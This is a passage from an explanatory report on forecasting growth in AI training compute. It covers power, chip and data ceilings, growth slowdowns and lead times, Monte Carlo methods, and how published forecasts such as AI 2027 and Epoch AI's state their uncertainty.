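| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP | 80% |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 82% |
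| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 FLOP | nearly 100% |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would probably become the bottleneck first, followed by chips. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and growing 4x a year for six years would multiply that by about 4,100, which also gives about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI therefore found that the limits would leave just enough room for the trend to continue until 2030.

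"Likely" is a little stronger than these ranges support. If the ceilings are independent, multiplying the chances in the table gives a combined chance of about a third. Even if they always moved together, the combined chance could not exceed the 50 percent for power. However, Epoch AI described its supply estimates as conservative, and it thought a developer could get much more power by paying for new plants three to five years ahead. If the chance for power were 80 percent, the combined chance would be 52 percent, again assuming independence. The conclusion therefore depends largely on how easily power companies can expand. Epoch AI thought they could do so more easily than chip makers, because the energy industry is less concentrated and has added 100 GW before.

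The estimate also covers only what is technically feasible. The report projected that such a run would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and left open whether anyone would pay for it. Willingness to spend acts as a fifth limit, so the chance that a developer will train such a model by 2030 is lower than the chance that one will be able to.

### Why threshold dates spread more than slowdown dates

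The slowdown date is when compute meets the lowest ceiling. By the earlier formula for threshold dates, compute that starts at C₀ with growth factor g reaches a ceiling L after

s = ln(L / C₀) / ln(g)

years. At 4x growth, moving the ceiling by a factor of 100 moves this date by ln 100 / ln 4, or 3.3 years. A forecaster can therefore know very little about the ceiling and still give a fairly narrow range for the slowdown date.

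When growth is slower, the same uncertainty about a limit produces a wider range of dates. To estimate when training runs will stop getting longer, Epoch AI repeatedly sampled a trend in run length and a maximum useful length, and calculated when the trend would reach the maximum. The maximum was uncertain by only a factor of 2.3, but run length grows 1.4x a year, so that uncertainty alone spreads the date over 2.5 years. With uncertainty about the trend included, the 90 percent interval for the date was four years wide.

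Ceilings can also rise as companies build power plants and factories. If compute grows 4x a year and the ceiling rises 1.4x, the ratio of compute to the ceiling grows by only 4 / 1.4, or about 2.9x, a year. A hundredfold range of possible ceilings then gives a 4.4-year range of slowdown dates.

Once compute meets the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the bottleneck allows. In *Slowdown After 2028*, that rate is 1.4x a year, the improvement in chip price-performance, because the essay expects spending on training systems to stop rising. A further factor of ten would take 1.7 years at 4x growth but 6.8 years at 1.4x. With h as the later growth factor and T as the target, the threshold date comes after

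t = ln(L / C₀) / ln(g) + ln(T / L) / ln(h)

years, provided that the ceiling is below the target.

For example, growing from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 to a target of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is a 400-fold increase. Without a limit, compute growing 4x a year reaches the target after 4.3 years, in late 2029. Epoch AI estimates that data movement would make three-month runs inefficient beyond 2 × 10^28 FLOP. If growth instead falls to 1.4x a year at that level, compute grows 40-fold in the first 2.7 years, until early 2028. The remaining tenfold increase takes another 6.8 years, which moves the target date to about the start of 2035.

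The next table repeats the calculation for ceilings across a hundredfold range.

| Ceiling | Slowdown date | Date of 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^27 FLOP | Mid-2026 | Early 2040 |
| 2 × 10^28 FLOP | Early 2028 | Start of 2035 |
| 2 × 10^29 FLOP | Late 2029 | Late 2029 |

The slowdown dates are 3.3 years apart, but the threshold dates are more than ten years apart. Each tenfold reduction in the ceiling makes the slowdown come 1.7 years earlier and delays the threshold date by about five years, because compute then has to grow by that factor of ten at the slow rate.

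The later growth factor affects the date about as much as the ceiling does. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* argued for 1.56x a year, combining 1.3x growth in chip production with 1.2x improvement in the chips. Part of the argument was that chip makers would have to cut their profit margins once demand grew more slowly. The essay's author replied that lower margins could reduce the cost of a training system by at most 60 percent, a one-time gain equal to 2.8 years of growth at 1.4x. With growth of 1.56x a year after early 2028, the target date would be spring 2033. With growth of 2.5x, the recent rate for chip sales, it would be autumn 2030.

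The starting point matters less. From GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2026, training compute reaches the target in mid-2030 without a limit and in autumn 2035 with a slowdown at 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

### A long tail, and sometimes two peaks

Uncertainty about the ceiling can delay a threshold date by many years, but it can't bring the date forward. Suppose the combined ceiling has a median of 2 × 10^29 FLOP and an 80 percent interval from 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30. Starting from GPT-6 Astra, compute grows 4x a year until it meets the ceiling, then 1.4x a year. Half the time the ceiling is above the target, and compute reaches the target in mid-2030, however high the ceiling is. There is a one in four chance that it gets there after spring 2033 and a one in ten chance after autumn 2035. The average date is early 2032, well after the median date of mid-2030.

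Only faster growth could bring the date forward, and growth of 6x instead of 4x would do so by less than a year.

A 2022 projection by Epoch AI shows the same lopsided pattern. The researchers simulated 10,000 paths for training compute, in which growth slowed gradually from a fast pace to roughly Moore's law, with a doubling time of about 20 months. They drew the date of this slowdown from three scenarios, centered roughly 8, 12 and 18 years ahead, with weights of 75, 20 and 5 percent. They also considered several estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative AI model. The projection reached the lowest of these in August 2030, with a 95 percent interval from January 2029 to May 2038. The interval extends 19 months before the central date and almost eight years after it.

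A slowdown in compute growth also delays higher thresholds more, because more of the growth needed to reach them happens at the slower rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found this pattern when they applied OpenAI's spending projection, in which growth slows around 2028, to forecasts of AI ability.

A distribution of dates can also have two peaks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nothing stops the trend before the target of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and a 50% chance of a bottleneck between 1 × 10^28 and 4 × 10^28 FLOP. Compute reaches the target in mid-2030 in the first case and between 2034 and 2037 in the second. The average date is about 2033, even though compute would almost certainly not reach the target that year.

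The data limit could split the likely dates into two groups with a gap between them. The limit may disappear if synthetic text can replace human writing; otherwise, sparse models could run short of text at around 10^28 FLOP. A forecaster who expects such a split should publish the probability for each year, because a median and a range would not show the gap.

### Lead times as a gradual drag

Growth may also slow gradually, without reaching a fixed limit. Edelman and Ho (2025), of Epoch AI, argue that larger projects take longer to complete and that this alone will slow the growth of compute. Investors could in theory pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, but the returns are too uncertain. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand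 in smaller steps instead, checking the returns from each before paying for the next.

Each step takes at least as long as its lead time, which here runs from planning a project to deploying the resulting model. Edelman and Ho estimate how the lead time grows with a company's investment in compute:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
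| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

As investment rises from $30 million to $300 billion, or four tenfold increases, the lead time grows by four to five years. This gives the paper's rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

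They apply the rule to OpenAI, estimating that it had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2x a year. Reaching $1 trillion requires a 67-fold increase, which takes 5.3 years at that rate. They estimate that OpenAI would get there around 2030, or around 2035 if lead times lengthen.

A 67-fold increase is 1.8 orders of magnitude, so the rule of adding one year per order of magnitude alone gives a date of about 2032, not 2035. Edelman and Ho say that the delays "accumulate" but give no formula.

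One way to get their result is to treat growth as a series of 2.2x steps that originally took a year each. Each step raises compute by 0.34 orders of magnitude, which adds 0.34 years to the lead time. If a company finishes one step before starting the next, the first takes 1.34 years, the second 1.68 and the fifth 2.7. The five steps together take an extra 0.34 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 5.1 years, which moves the date from 2030 to 2035. By the fifth step, growth has fallen from 2.2x to about 1.3x a year.

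The difference between 2032 and 2035 therefore depends on whether investors wait for one data center to earn money before ordering the next. If a company orders sooner, projects overlap. A longer lead time then means that the company must order earlier, but the delay does not repeat at every step. AI companies have often ordered this way, as Anthropic did when it announced its $50 billion construction plan.

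The size of the effect is also uncertain. The article mostly uses a year per tenfold increase, but near the end it refers to 8 months and says 4 months is plausible. In the step-by-step calculation, the total delay would be 3.4 years with 8 months and 1.7 years with 4 months.

Edelman and Ho discuss several objections:

- **Builders can work faster.** xAI completed its first Colossus data center, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes one to two years.
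- **Some steps can overlap.** A company can apply for permits before it has funding, and it can open a large site one building at a time.
- **Investors may not need to wait.** Better tests could predict a model's economic value before the developer deploys it.
- **Governments or automation could help.** A national crash program could pay for speed, and robots might eventually do some of the construction.

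They still expect lead times to slow growth, though perhaps by less than they estimate.

Colossus is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had no computing capacity in February 2025 and was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents about 16 months later, in July 2026. The company built the first site in four months, so the second, roughly eleven times as large, was due to take about a year longer. That difference is close to what the rule predicts, though two sites are weak evidence.

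According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), construction times for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI starts counting when land clearing appears in satellite images or permits, so these times exclude the earlier planning and fundraising that Edelman and Ho count.

Spending has not slowed so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3x a year, faster than the 2.2x that Edelman and Ho started from. OpenAI rents most of its compute, so it can grow for a while by taking over capacity that others have already built. But its plans for electrical power imply a mild slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the company forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity will grow 2.5x a year from the end of 2025, compared with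 about 3x in each of the two previous years.

The largest single data centers will provide another test. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and expected growth to return to the trend when two very large sites open around the end of that year. If Meta's Hyperion opens on schedule in January 2028, the size of the largest site will be only about four months behind the trend. That gap would be too small to distinguish a lasting slowdown from the uneven timing of a few big projects.

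Europe 2031, a European scenario, builds on the compute forecast for AI 2027 and includes a stronger slowdown. It assumes that the growth of world AI compute has already fallen from 3.4x to about 2.2x a year and will fall to 1.25x by 2031, mainly because ASML can make only a limited number of the machines that print the most advanced chips. World capacity rises from 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031, whereas constant growth of 2.2x a year for five years would bring it to more than 1,500 GW.

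A gradual decline in growth can delay a threshold about as much as a sudden break. If training compute starts from GPT-6 Astra and its growth falls evenly from 4x to 1.4x a year over five years, it reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2034. That is about a year earlier than with a sudden break at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, but the data would show no clear date when the slowdown began.

### A Monte Carlo recipe

A forecaster can combine these uncertainties with a short Monte Carlo simulation:

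1. Draw a current level, C₀, such as GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute with its margin of error.
2. Draw a growth factor, g, from a range that allows for future shocks as well as uncertainty about the past average.
3. Draw a slowdown date, s years from the start.
4. Draw a later growth factor, h.
5. Calculate the level at the slowdown, C₀ × g^s. If it is at or above the target T, the threshold date is ln(T / C₀) / ln(g) years away. Otherwise it is s + ln(T / (C₀ × g^s)) / ln(h) years away.
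6. Repeat at least 10,000 times, sort the dates and read off the percentiles.

For example, in one draw, compute might start at 9 × 10^26 FLOP and grow 4.5x a year for 2.5 years, then 1.6x a year. It reaches 3.9 × 10^28 FLOP by the time growth slows. Growing by the remaining factor of 5.2 takes another 3.5 years, so this draw reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP after six years, in autumn 2032.

Step 3 needs care because the slowdown date usually depends on the growth factor. Suppose a forecaster draws a slowdown after three years. If compute grows 4x a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, it will have reached 6 × 10^28 FLOP by then and will need another 3.6 years to reach the target. If it grows 6x a year, it will already have reached the target, so the two dates are 3.6 years apart.

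If the slowdown comes from a ceiling at 6 × 10^28 FLOP, however, the faster path reaches it after 2.3 years and then slows too, so the two paths reach the target eight months apart. When physical limits cause the slowdown, the forecaster should therefore sample the ceiling and calculate the date of the slowdown from it. Sampling the date directly makes more sense for events unrelated to the level of compute, such as a financial crisis.

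### Fixed and rising chances of a slowdown

A forecaster who draws the slowdown date directly has to decide how likely a slowdown is in each year. The simplest choice is a fixed yearly chance, p, which gives a probability of (1 − p)^t that the trend survives for t years. Gott's rule and Lindy's rule imply that the chance falls as a trend gets older. Ceilings imply that it rises, because every year of growth brings compute closer to them.

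In the earlier example, with a median ceiling of 2 × 10^29 FLOP and 4x growth from GPT-6 Astra, the chance of reaching the ceiling is 1 percent in the first year, 6 percent in the second, 19 percent in the third and 39 percent in the fourth. Each figure assumes that the trend has continued until the start of that year. The early figures are probably too low because Epoch AI estimated its ceilings for 2030, and fewer power plants and chip factories will exist in 2027.

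Past data give a rough estimate of a fixed yearly chance of a slowdown. Epoch AI found strong evidence of one slowdown in the growth of the largest training runs, to 4.2x a year after about 2018, although the date and growth rates depend on how the analyst fits the data. One slowdown in the 16 years since 2010 suggests a yearly chance of about 6 percent. A fall to 1.4x a year should be less likely, because growth after that slowdown was still 4.2x.

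Some causes of a slowdown have little to do with physical limits. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* names changes in how society coordinates AI development, including investor sentiment, as the most credible reasons for a deviation from trend before 2030. A forecast can include both kinds of cause by adding a small fixed chance of a slowdown to the rising chance from physical limits.

The next table compares three assumptions. In each, compute starts at the level of GPT-6 Astra and grows 4x a year until a slowdown, then 1.4x a year after that. With the fixed chance of 16 percent, the trend has a 50 percent chance of reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the same as with the ceiling.

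| Yearly chance of a slowdown | Chance of reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP on trend | Median date | One in four later than | One in ten later than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 16% | 50% | Mid-2030 | Mid-2037 | Late 2040 |
| Rising toward the ceiling | 50% | Mid-2030 | Spring 2033 | Autumn 2035 |
| Rising, plus a fixed 5% | 41% | Mid-2031 | Late 2034 | Early 2038 |

The first two assumptions give the same median but very different tails. With a fixed chance, a slowdown is fairly likely in the first year or two, when compute is still far below the target. A slowdown that comes one year earlier delays the threshold date by about three years. With a rising chance, most slowdowns come late, when compute is already close to the target. Because early slowdowns cause the longest delays, adding a chance of just 5 percent a year moves the one-in-ten date from autumn 2035 to early 2038.

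With a fixed chance of a slowdown, the long tails depend on the slowdown being permanent. A shortage of electricity or chips can last for many years, but investors who lose confidence in AI may regain it. If a financial slump held growth at 1.4x for only two years and 4x growth then resumed, the slump would delay the target by about a year and a half, no matter when it began.

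## How published forecasts state their uncertainty

Two forecasts can give the same median date for a threshold but very different chances of a long delay, so readers need more than the median to compare them. Forecasters describe this uncertainty in several ways, from a range of growth rates to a full simulation, but each method leaves out part of it.

### A trend with a list of risks

In *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI assumes that the compute used in the largest training runs will keep growing 4x to 5x a year unless there is good reason to expect a change. It examines investment, data, power, chips and latency, and finds no "single compelling argument" that growth will stop before 2030. It expects runs of about 10^29 FLOP by then, 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of the report. The hardware for such a run would cost about $200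 billion, close to 1 percent of US GDP.

In the report, Epoch AI addresses a slowdown only by listing possible causes, such as a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation or a shortage of chips or energy. It does not estimate how likely any of them is.

The range of 4x to 5x is therefore not a prediction interval. Over four and a half years, the two rates give results only a factor of 2.7 apart, whereas the 90 percent interval for a five-year forecast in the earlier random-walk example extended a factor of 9.5 in each direction.

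Readers can check several of the report's numbers as 2030 approaches. Besides the size of the largest run, Epoch AI projects that the installed capacity of leading AI chips will grow 2.3x a year and the power demand of frontier AI 2.1x a year. The main prediction is harder to check because the target depends on the baseline. A thousandfold increase from 10^26 FLOP gives 10^29, but Grok 4, the largest known run at the time, had used about 5 × 10^26, which would put the target at 5 × 10^29.

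The difference moves the date by about a year. If compute grows 4x to 5x a year from GPT-6 Astra's level, it reaches 10^29 FLOP between August 2029 and early 2030, and 5 × 10^29 between August 2030 and spring 2031. A reader who checks the forecast at the start of 2030 could find it almost exactly right or five times too high, depending on which figure they use.

### Scenarios

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses three scenarios to project how many notable models will exceed a given training compute threshold. For each year, Epoch AI estimates the compute of the largest training run from the hardware's cost, its price-performance and the length of the run. It then assigns compute to the year's other models, based on how far models have fallen below the largest one in the past, and counts those above the threshold.

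The scenarios differ in three inputs: investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models released each year, and the number of models trained with more than a tenth of that run's compute.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
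| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Growth slows because investment slows. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, companies finish the clusters already under construction, and spending then levels off. In the median scenario, investment about triples each year until 2030, then grows only 20 percent a year because power and chips run short.

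Epoch AI also gives each scenario an 80 percent interval. Because investment is fixed within a scenario, the interval covers uncertainty only in price-performance, run length and the spread of compute across models. Investment affects the counts much more than price-performance or run length does, so a reader who takes the interval around the median scenario as the full range will be overconfident.

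Epoch AI gives no probabilities for the scenarios themselves. It describes the outer two as plausible extremes, which could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a hundred. If the count at the start of 2027 is 12, the conservative scenario will have come closest, but the forecast gives readers no way to judge how surprising that result is.

The count also depends on Epoch AI's rules. Epoch AI does not separately count a model that a developer makes by further training an existing one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one. It counts only notable models, and in 2025 it considered 156 of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP to be notable. A low count could mean that growth was slow or that many developers did not disclose enough to estimate their models' compute.

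*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a single 90 percent confidence interval for the number of models above the same threshold, 10^26 FLOP, through 2028. The interval runs from 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. Interpolating between Epoch AI's dates gives about 120 models at the end of 2028 in the median scenario, and about 33 and 280 in the other two. The single interval is much narrower than the range across those scenarios. It is also easier to score, because the true count should fall outside it only one time in ten.

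The same paper also forecasts that 6 to 35 models will be within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. This threshold rises with the largest run, so the forecast depends much less on how fast compute grows. A regulator could use such a threshold to cover a fairly stable number of models.

Whitfill and colleagues compare two paths for OpenAI's compute. In one, compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. In the other, it follows the company's projection to 2030 and then keeps growing at the rate projected for 2029–2030. Comparing fixed paths shows how much a slowdown would matter, but not how likely one is.

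### Simulations

A simulation can attach probabilities to dates. The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI model, then calculated when a developer could afford it. In the simulation, spending on the largest training run grew quickly at first and later only as fast as the economy, so compute growth slowed even without a shortage of chips or power. The median date was about 2050.

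Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes in such assumptions can move the forecast date by decades. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and the researchers directed and checked the work. Readers can compare Cotra's spending and hardware assumptions with what happened, but they can't check her estimate of the compute required until someone builds the kind of AI she forecast.

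Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also links investment in training runs to the growth of the world economy. The historical record gives little guidance on how fast spending will rise before it slows, because Epoch AI's estimate of growth in investment in large runs from 2015 to 2022 ranges from 26 to 151 percent a year. Over five years, spending would triple at the low end and grow 100-fold at the high end.

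The AI 2027 compute forecast gives mostly single estimates instead of distributions. It splits the growth of chip output into a 1.35x yearly improvement in chip efficiency and a 1.65x yearly increase in production. AI 2027 gets the production figure by assuming that packaging and memory capacity double each year, then dividing by 1.2 because the chips become harder to make. It expects a wafer shortage to slow production growth to around 1.25x a year after 2027. If efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, the growth of total computing power produced falls from about 2.25x to 1.7x a year.

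The forecast labels its sections on chip production and on who will own the chips "uncertain but informed", and its section on how companies will use them "a best guess not an informed forecast". Readers can use these labels to judge which sections to trust more, but not how far off the numbers could be. The forecast's single estimates are easy to check, such as a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP that ends in March 2027.

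AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a separate supplement, predicts when a leading company will have an AI that can do all the coding work of its best engineers, much faster and more cheaply. In its model, compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale after 2028, to 2.35x a year. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic called that pace implausible after 2028. One of the model's builders replied that the rates were "quick guesses" but would hardly affect the median.

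The builder's reply is reasonable about the median. If more than half of the simulated dates fall before the slowdown has had much effect, changing the later growth rate cannot move the median far, but it can move the late dates by decades. The builder agreed that the forecast should have a long tail, and put the 90th percentile after 2050.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a more detailed simulation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by improvements in software efficiency. It estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs by extrapolating METR's time horizons, then simulates when the leading developer will have that much.

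The simulation represents the compute slowdown with new projections of the developer's compute and research staff, both of which grow more slowly in later years. Together, these projections delay the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by about a year compared with the AI 2027 model. The simulation draws many other parameters at random, but the group says that only some are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. Readers can check the compute projection and the time horizons each year, long before the actual arrival date is known.

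### A claim in two phases

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov forecasts growth without running a simulation or giving an interval. The forecast starts from the systems used for training. GPT-4 was trained on about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022, and OpenAI's Abilene site was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. The Abilene system would have about 160 times the computing power, which is growth of 3.55x a year over four years.

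The cost of such systems was rising 2.35x a year. Abilene's chips and buildings would cost around $25 billion, so a system in 2028 would cost about $140 billion and one in 2030 about $770 billion. Nesov considers the 2028 system "borderline plausible" and thinks nobody will pay for the 2030 one unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, compute growth would fall to 1.4x a year, the rate at which price-performance improves. Training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

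The 2050 date depends almost entirely on the later growth rate. At 1.56x a year, the rate one reader proposed, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years and end around 2045. At the 2.35x a year in AI 2027's timelines model, it would take nine years and end around 2037.

Part of the claim is easy to check, namely that by 2028 there should be a training system that costs about $140 billion and can train a model with about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The condition is much harder to judge, because Nesov does not say how much revenue would count as a transformative success. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of $105 billion in August 2026 could be seen as the start of one, or as too little to pay for even one such system a year.

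Nesov also gives no probability that the condition will be met, so readers have to choose their own. Their choice moves the date of a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run by about three years. That run would be four times as large as Nesov's 2028 run.

### Crowds and expert panels

Another approach is to ask many people and combine their answers. The best-known forecasts of this kind estimate when AI will reach some level of ability. Each participant may have a view on compute growth, but the published median does not show those views.

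On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. Metaculus needs questions with checkable answers, so it defines general intelligence by specific tests, which are easier to meet than many other definitions. Its forecasters have a good record on short-term questions, but that is weak evidence that they can predict a date years away.

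Expert surveys are very sensitive to wording. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. When asked about the full automation of labor, they gave a median of 2116. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the median from a similar survey in 2022. Differences this large suggest that the medians are much less precise than they look.

Forecasters can also apply expert judgment directly to compute. In March 2025, while preparing its scenarios, Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff for a median and an 80 percent range for investment in the largest training run in 2028. It chose investment paths that roughly matched their average forecast, so the scenarios reflect the staff's views. The match is not independent support for the scenarios, because colleagues at one institute work from the same data and read the same arguments.

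### Agreement on the date, disagreement on what follows

The next table compares the explicit slowdowns. The model-count projection's growth of about 1.6x combines Epoch AI's figure of 20 percent growth in investment with a 1.35x improvement in price-performance, and assumes that training runs do not get longer.

| Forecast | Growth before | Slowdown | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, model counts, median scenario | 4.6x | After 2030 | About 1.6x |
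| AI 2027, timelines model | About 5.5x | After 2028 | 2.35x |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 3.55x | After about 2028 | 1.4x |
| AI 2027, world output of AI computing power | 2.25x | After 2027 | About 1.7x |

The four forecasts have the slowdown starting within about three years of each other, but they differ far more on the growth rate afterwards. Over five years, training compute would grow 5-fold at 1.4x a year and 72-fold at 2.35x a year. None of the four forecasts includes a range for that later rate.

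A single company's compute can grow for a few years at a faster rate than the last row shows, because the company can take a larger share of the world's total.

### What the published ranges leave out

Many forecast ranges depend on an assumption that readers can easily miss. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project states that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. Its earlier forecasts were unclear about this. Some of the forecasters were already making that assumption, but the supplementary material implied the opposite.

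A forecast range that assumes no bottleneck will appear can be much less likely to contain the true value than its stated probability. Suppose a range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value if no bottleneck appears, and there is a 30 percent chance of a bottleneck that would push compute below the range. The chance that the range contains the true value is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent.

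A range can also be too narrow or too wide if the forecaster misjudges how the inputs are correlated. Suppose a forecaster multiplies three inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. If the inputs are independent, high values of one often offset low values of another, and the product is uncertain by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. If they always move together, it is uncertain by a factor of 8. Forecasters often assume independence because they have too little data to estimate the correlations. In Epoch AI's model-count scenarios, by contrast, investment, the number of models and the number near the frontier are all low in one scenario and all high in another.

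A median quoted alone doesn't show how much later than the median a forecaster thinks the event could happen. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder. Lifland's 10th percentile was mid-2027, five years before the median, and the 90th percentile was 2085, more than 50 years after it. Someone who read only "2032" might plan for an error of a few years in either direction.

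### Doubt about the model itself

A simulation can vary every input and still be wrong because its equations are wrong. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the most influential compute-based models, including Cotra's. The AI Futures Project's own revision shows how much the choice of model can matter. With Lifland's median parameters, its December 2025 model put a superhuman coder almost five years later than the AI 2027 model had. The group attributes the difference to four changes:

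- a smaller speed-up from AI systems that help with research (about two years)
- slower growth in compute and staff (about one year)
- a limit on research from the compute available for experiments (about one year)
- updated estimates of other parameters (about one year)

The first change came partly from correcting two mistakes: the old model ignored that software improvements become harder to find, and it contained a bug. Random sampling within the old model would not have revealed either one.

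Two Epoch AI publications from 2025 conflict in a similar way. *AI in 2030* concludes that exponential growth will probably continue to 2030, while Edelman and Ho, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, expect growth to slow soon. A reader who sees only one of them gets a misleading impression of how settled the question is, even within one institute.

Forecasters can account for this kind of doubt by combining several models. If each model gets a weight, the variance of the combined forecast is

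total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their means

Suppose two equally weighted models give average dates of 2030 and 2036, each with a standard deviation of two years. The variance within the models is 4 and the variance between them is 9, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. The combined standard deviation is √13, or about 3.6 years.

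The AI Futures Project now combines three ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They are based on METR's time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the leading AI developer's revenue. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, became slightly more confident after finding that all three gave nearly the same date.

That agreement is some evidence about how much effective compute the milestone needs, but not about future compute growth, because all three methods use the same projections for compute and staff. The group had not updated these projections since December 2025. If the compute projection is too high, all three dates will be too early. Adding a second compute projection with an earlier slowdown would test how much the dates depend on the first.

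Some forecasters also widen the model's results by hand. Lifland moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of data. The later model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thought these probabilities were overconfident and reduced them to 60 and 80 percent, which almost doubles the chance of a date after January 2035.

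The size of such adjustments is a matter of judgment, but Lifland had some evidence for making one. Lifland had moved the AI 2027 model's median from December 2028 to 2030, and later thought the adjusted date looked more accurate. The group publishes both the model's result and the adjusted forecast, so readers can judge later whether the adjustments help.

Readers can also judge a forecast's uncertainty by how much later updates change it. Within about a month of the AI 2027 timelines forecast's publication, Lifland made its dates later in response to feedback. In *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revisions of a year or more within a few months suggest that each median was uncertain by at least that much when it appeared.

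A forecast's date can change between updates because of new evidence, a new method or a different question, so readers comparing updates also need to know whether the question changed. The first-quarter update switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements, and the later one made explicit that it assumed no government slowdown.

### Acting on a wide range

One objection to a range such as 2027 to 2085 is that it is too wide to use. A company must either build a power plant or not, however uncertain the forecast is, and officials can use such a range to justify almost any policy. Sarma and colleagues add that a probability alone often does not help, because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to show whether a particular decision would affect it.

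A wide distribution can still lead to a clear decision if the forecaster publishes the probabilities by date. For example, a supplier might lose $1 million for each year a unit of capacity stands idle and $3 million for each year a customer needs it and cannot get it. The supplier should have the unit ready once the chance that a customer needs it exceeds 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 percent.

In the earlier simulation, which combined a rising risk of a slowdown with a fixed risk of 5 percent a year, compute had a 41 percent chance of staying on trend and reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP in mid-2030. The supplier should therefore be ready by then, although the median date is a year later. If idle capacity cost three times as much as a shortage, the supplier should wait until the chance reached 75 percent, in late 2034. The same forecast leads to dates more than four years apart, and the median is the right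 date only if idle capacity and a shortage cost the same.

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for and choosing in advance which observations would change the plan. This works well for decisions people can postpone or reverse, but less well for power plants and chip factories, which take years to build. A slowdown can take about three years to confirm, and by then a data center with a two-year lead time would already be finished.

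## How earlier extrapolations turned out

People have extrapolated AI compute since at least 2018, and internet traffic, solar power and transistors for much longer. Enough of their target dates have passed to test the methods. Some forecasts were thousands of times too high, and others were far too low.

### The 3.4-month doubling

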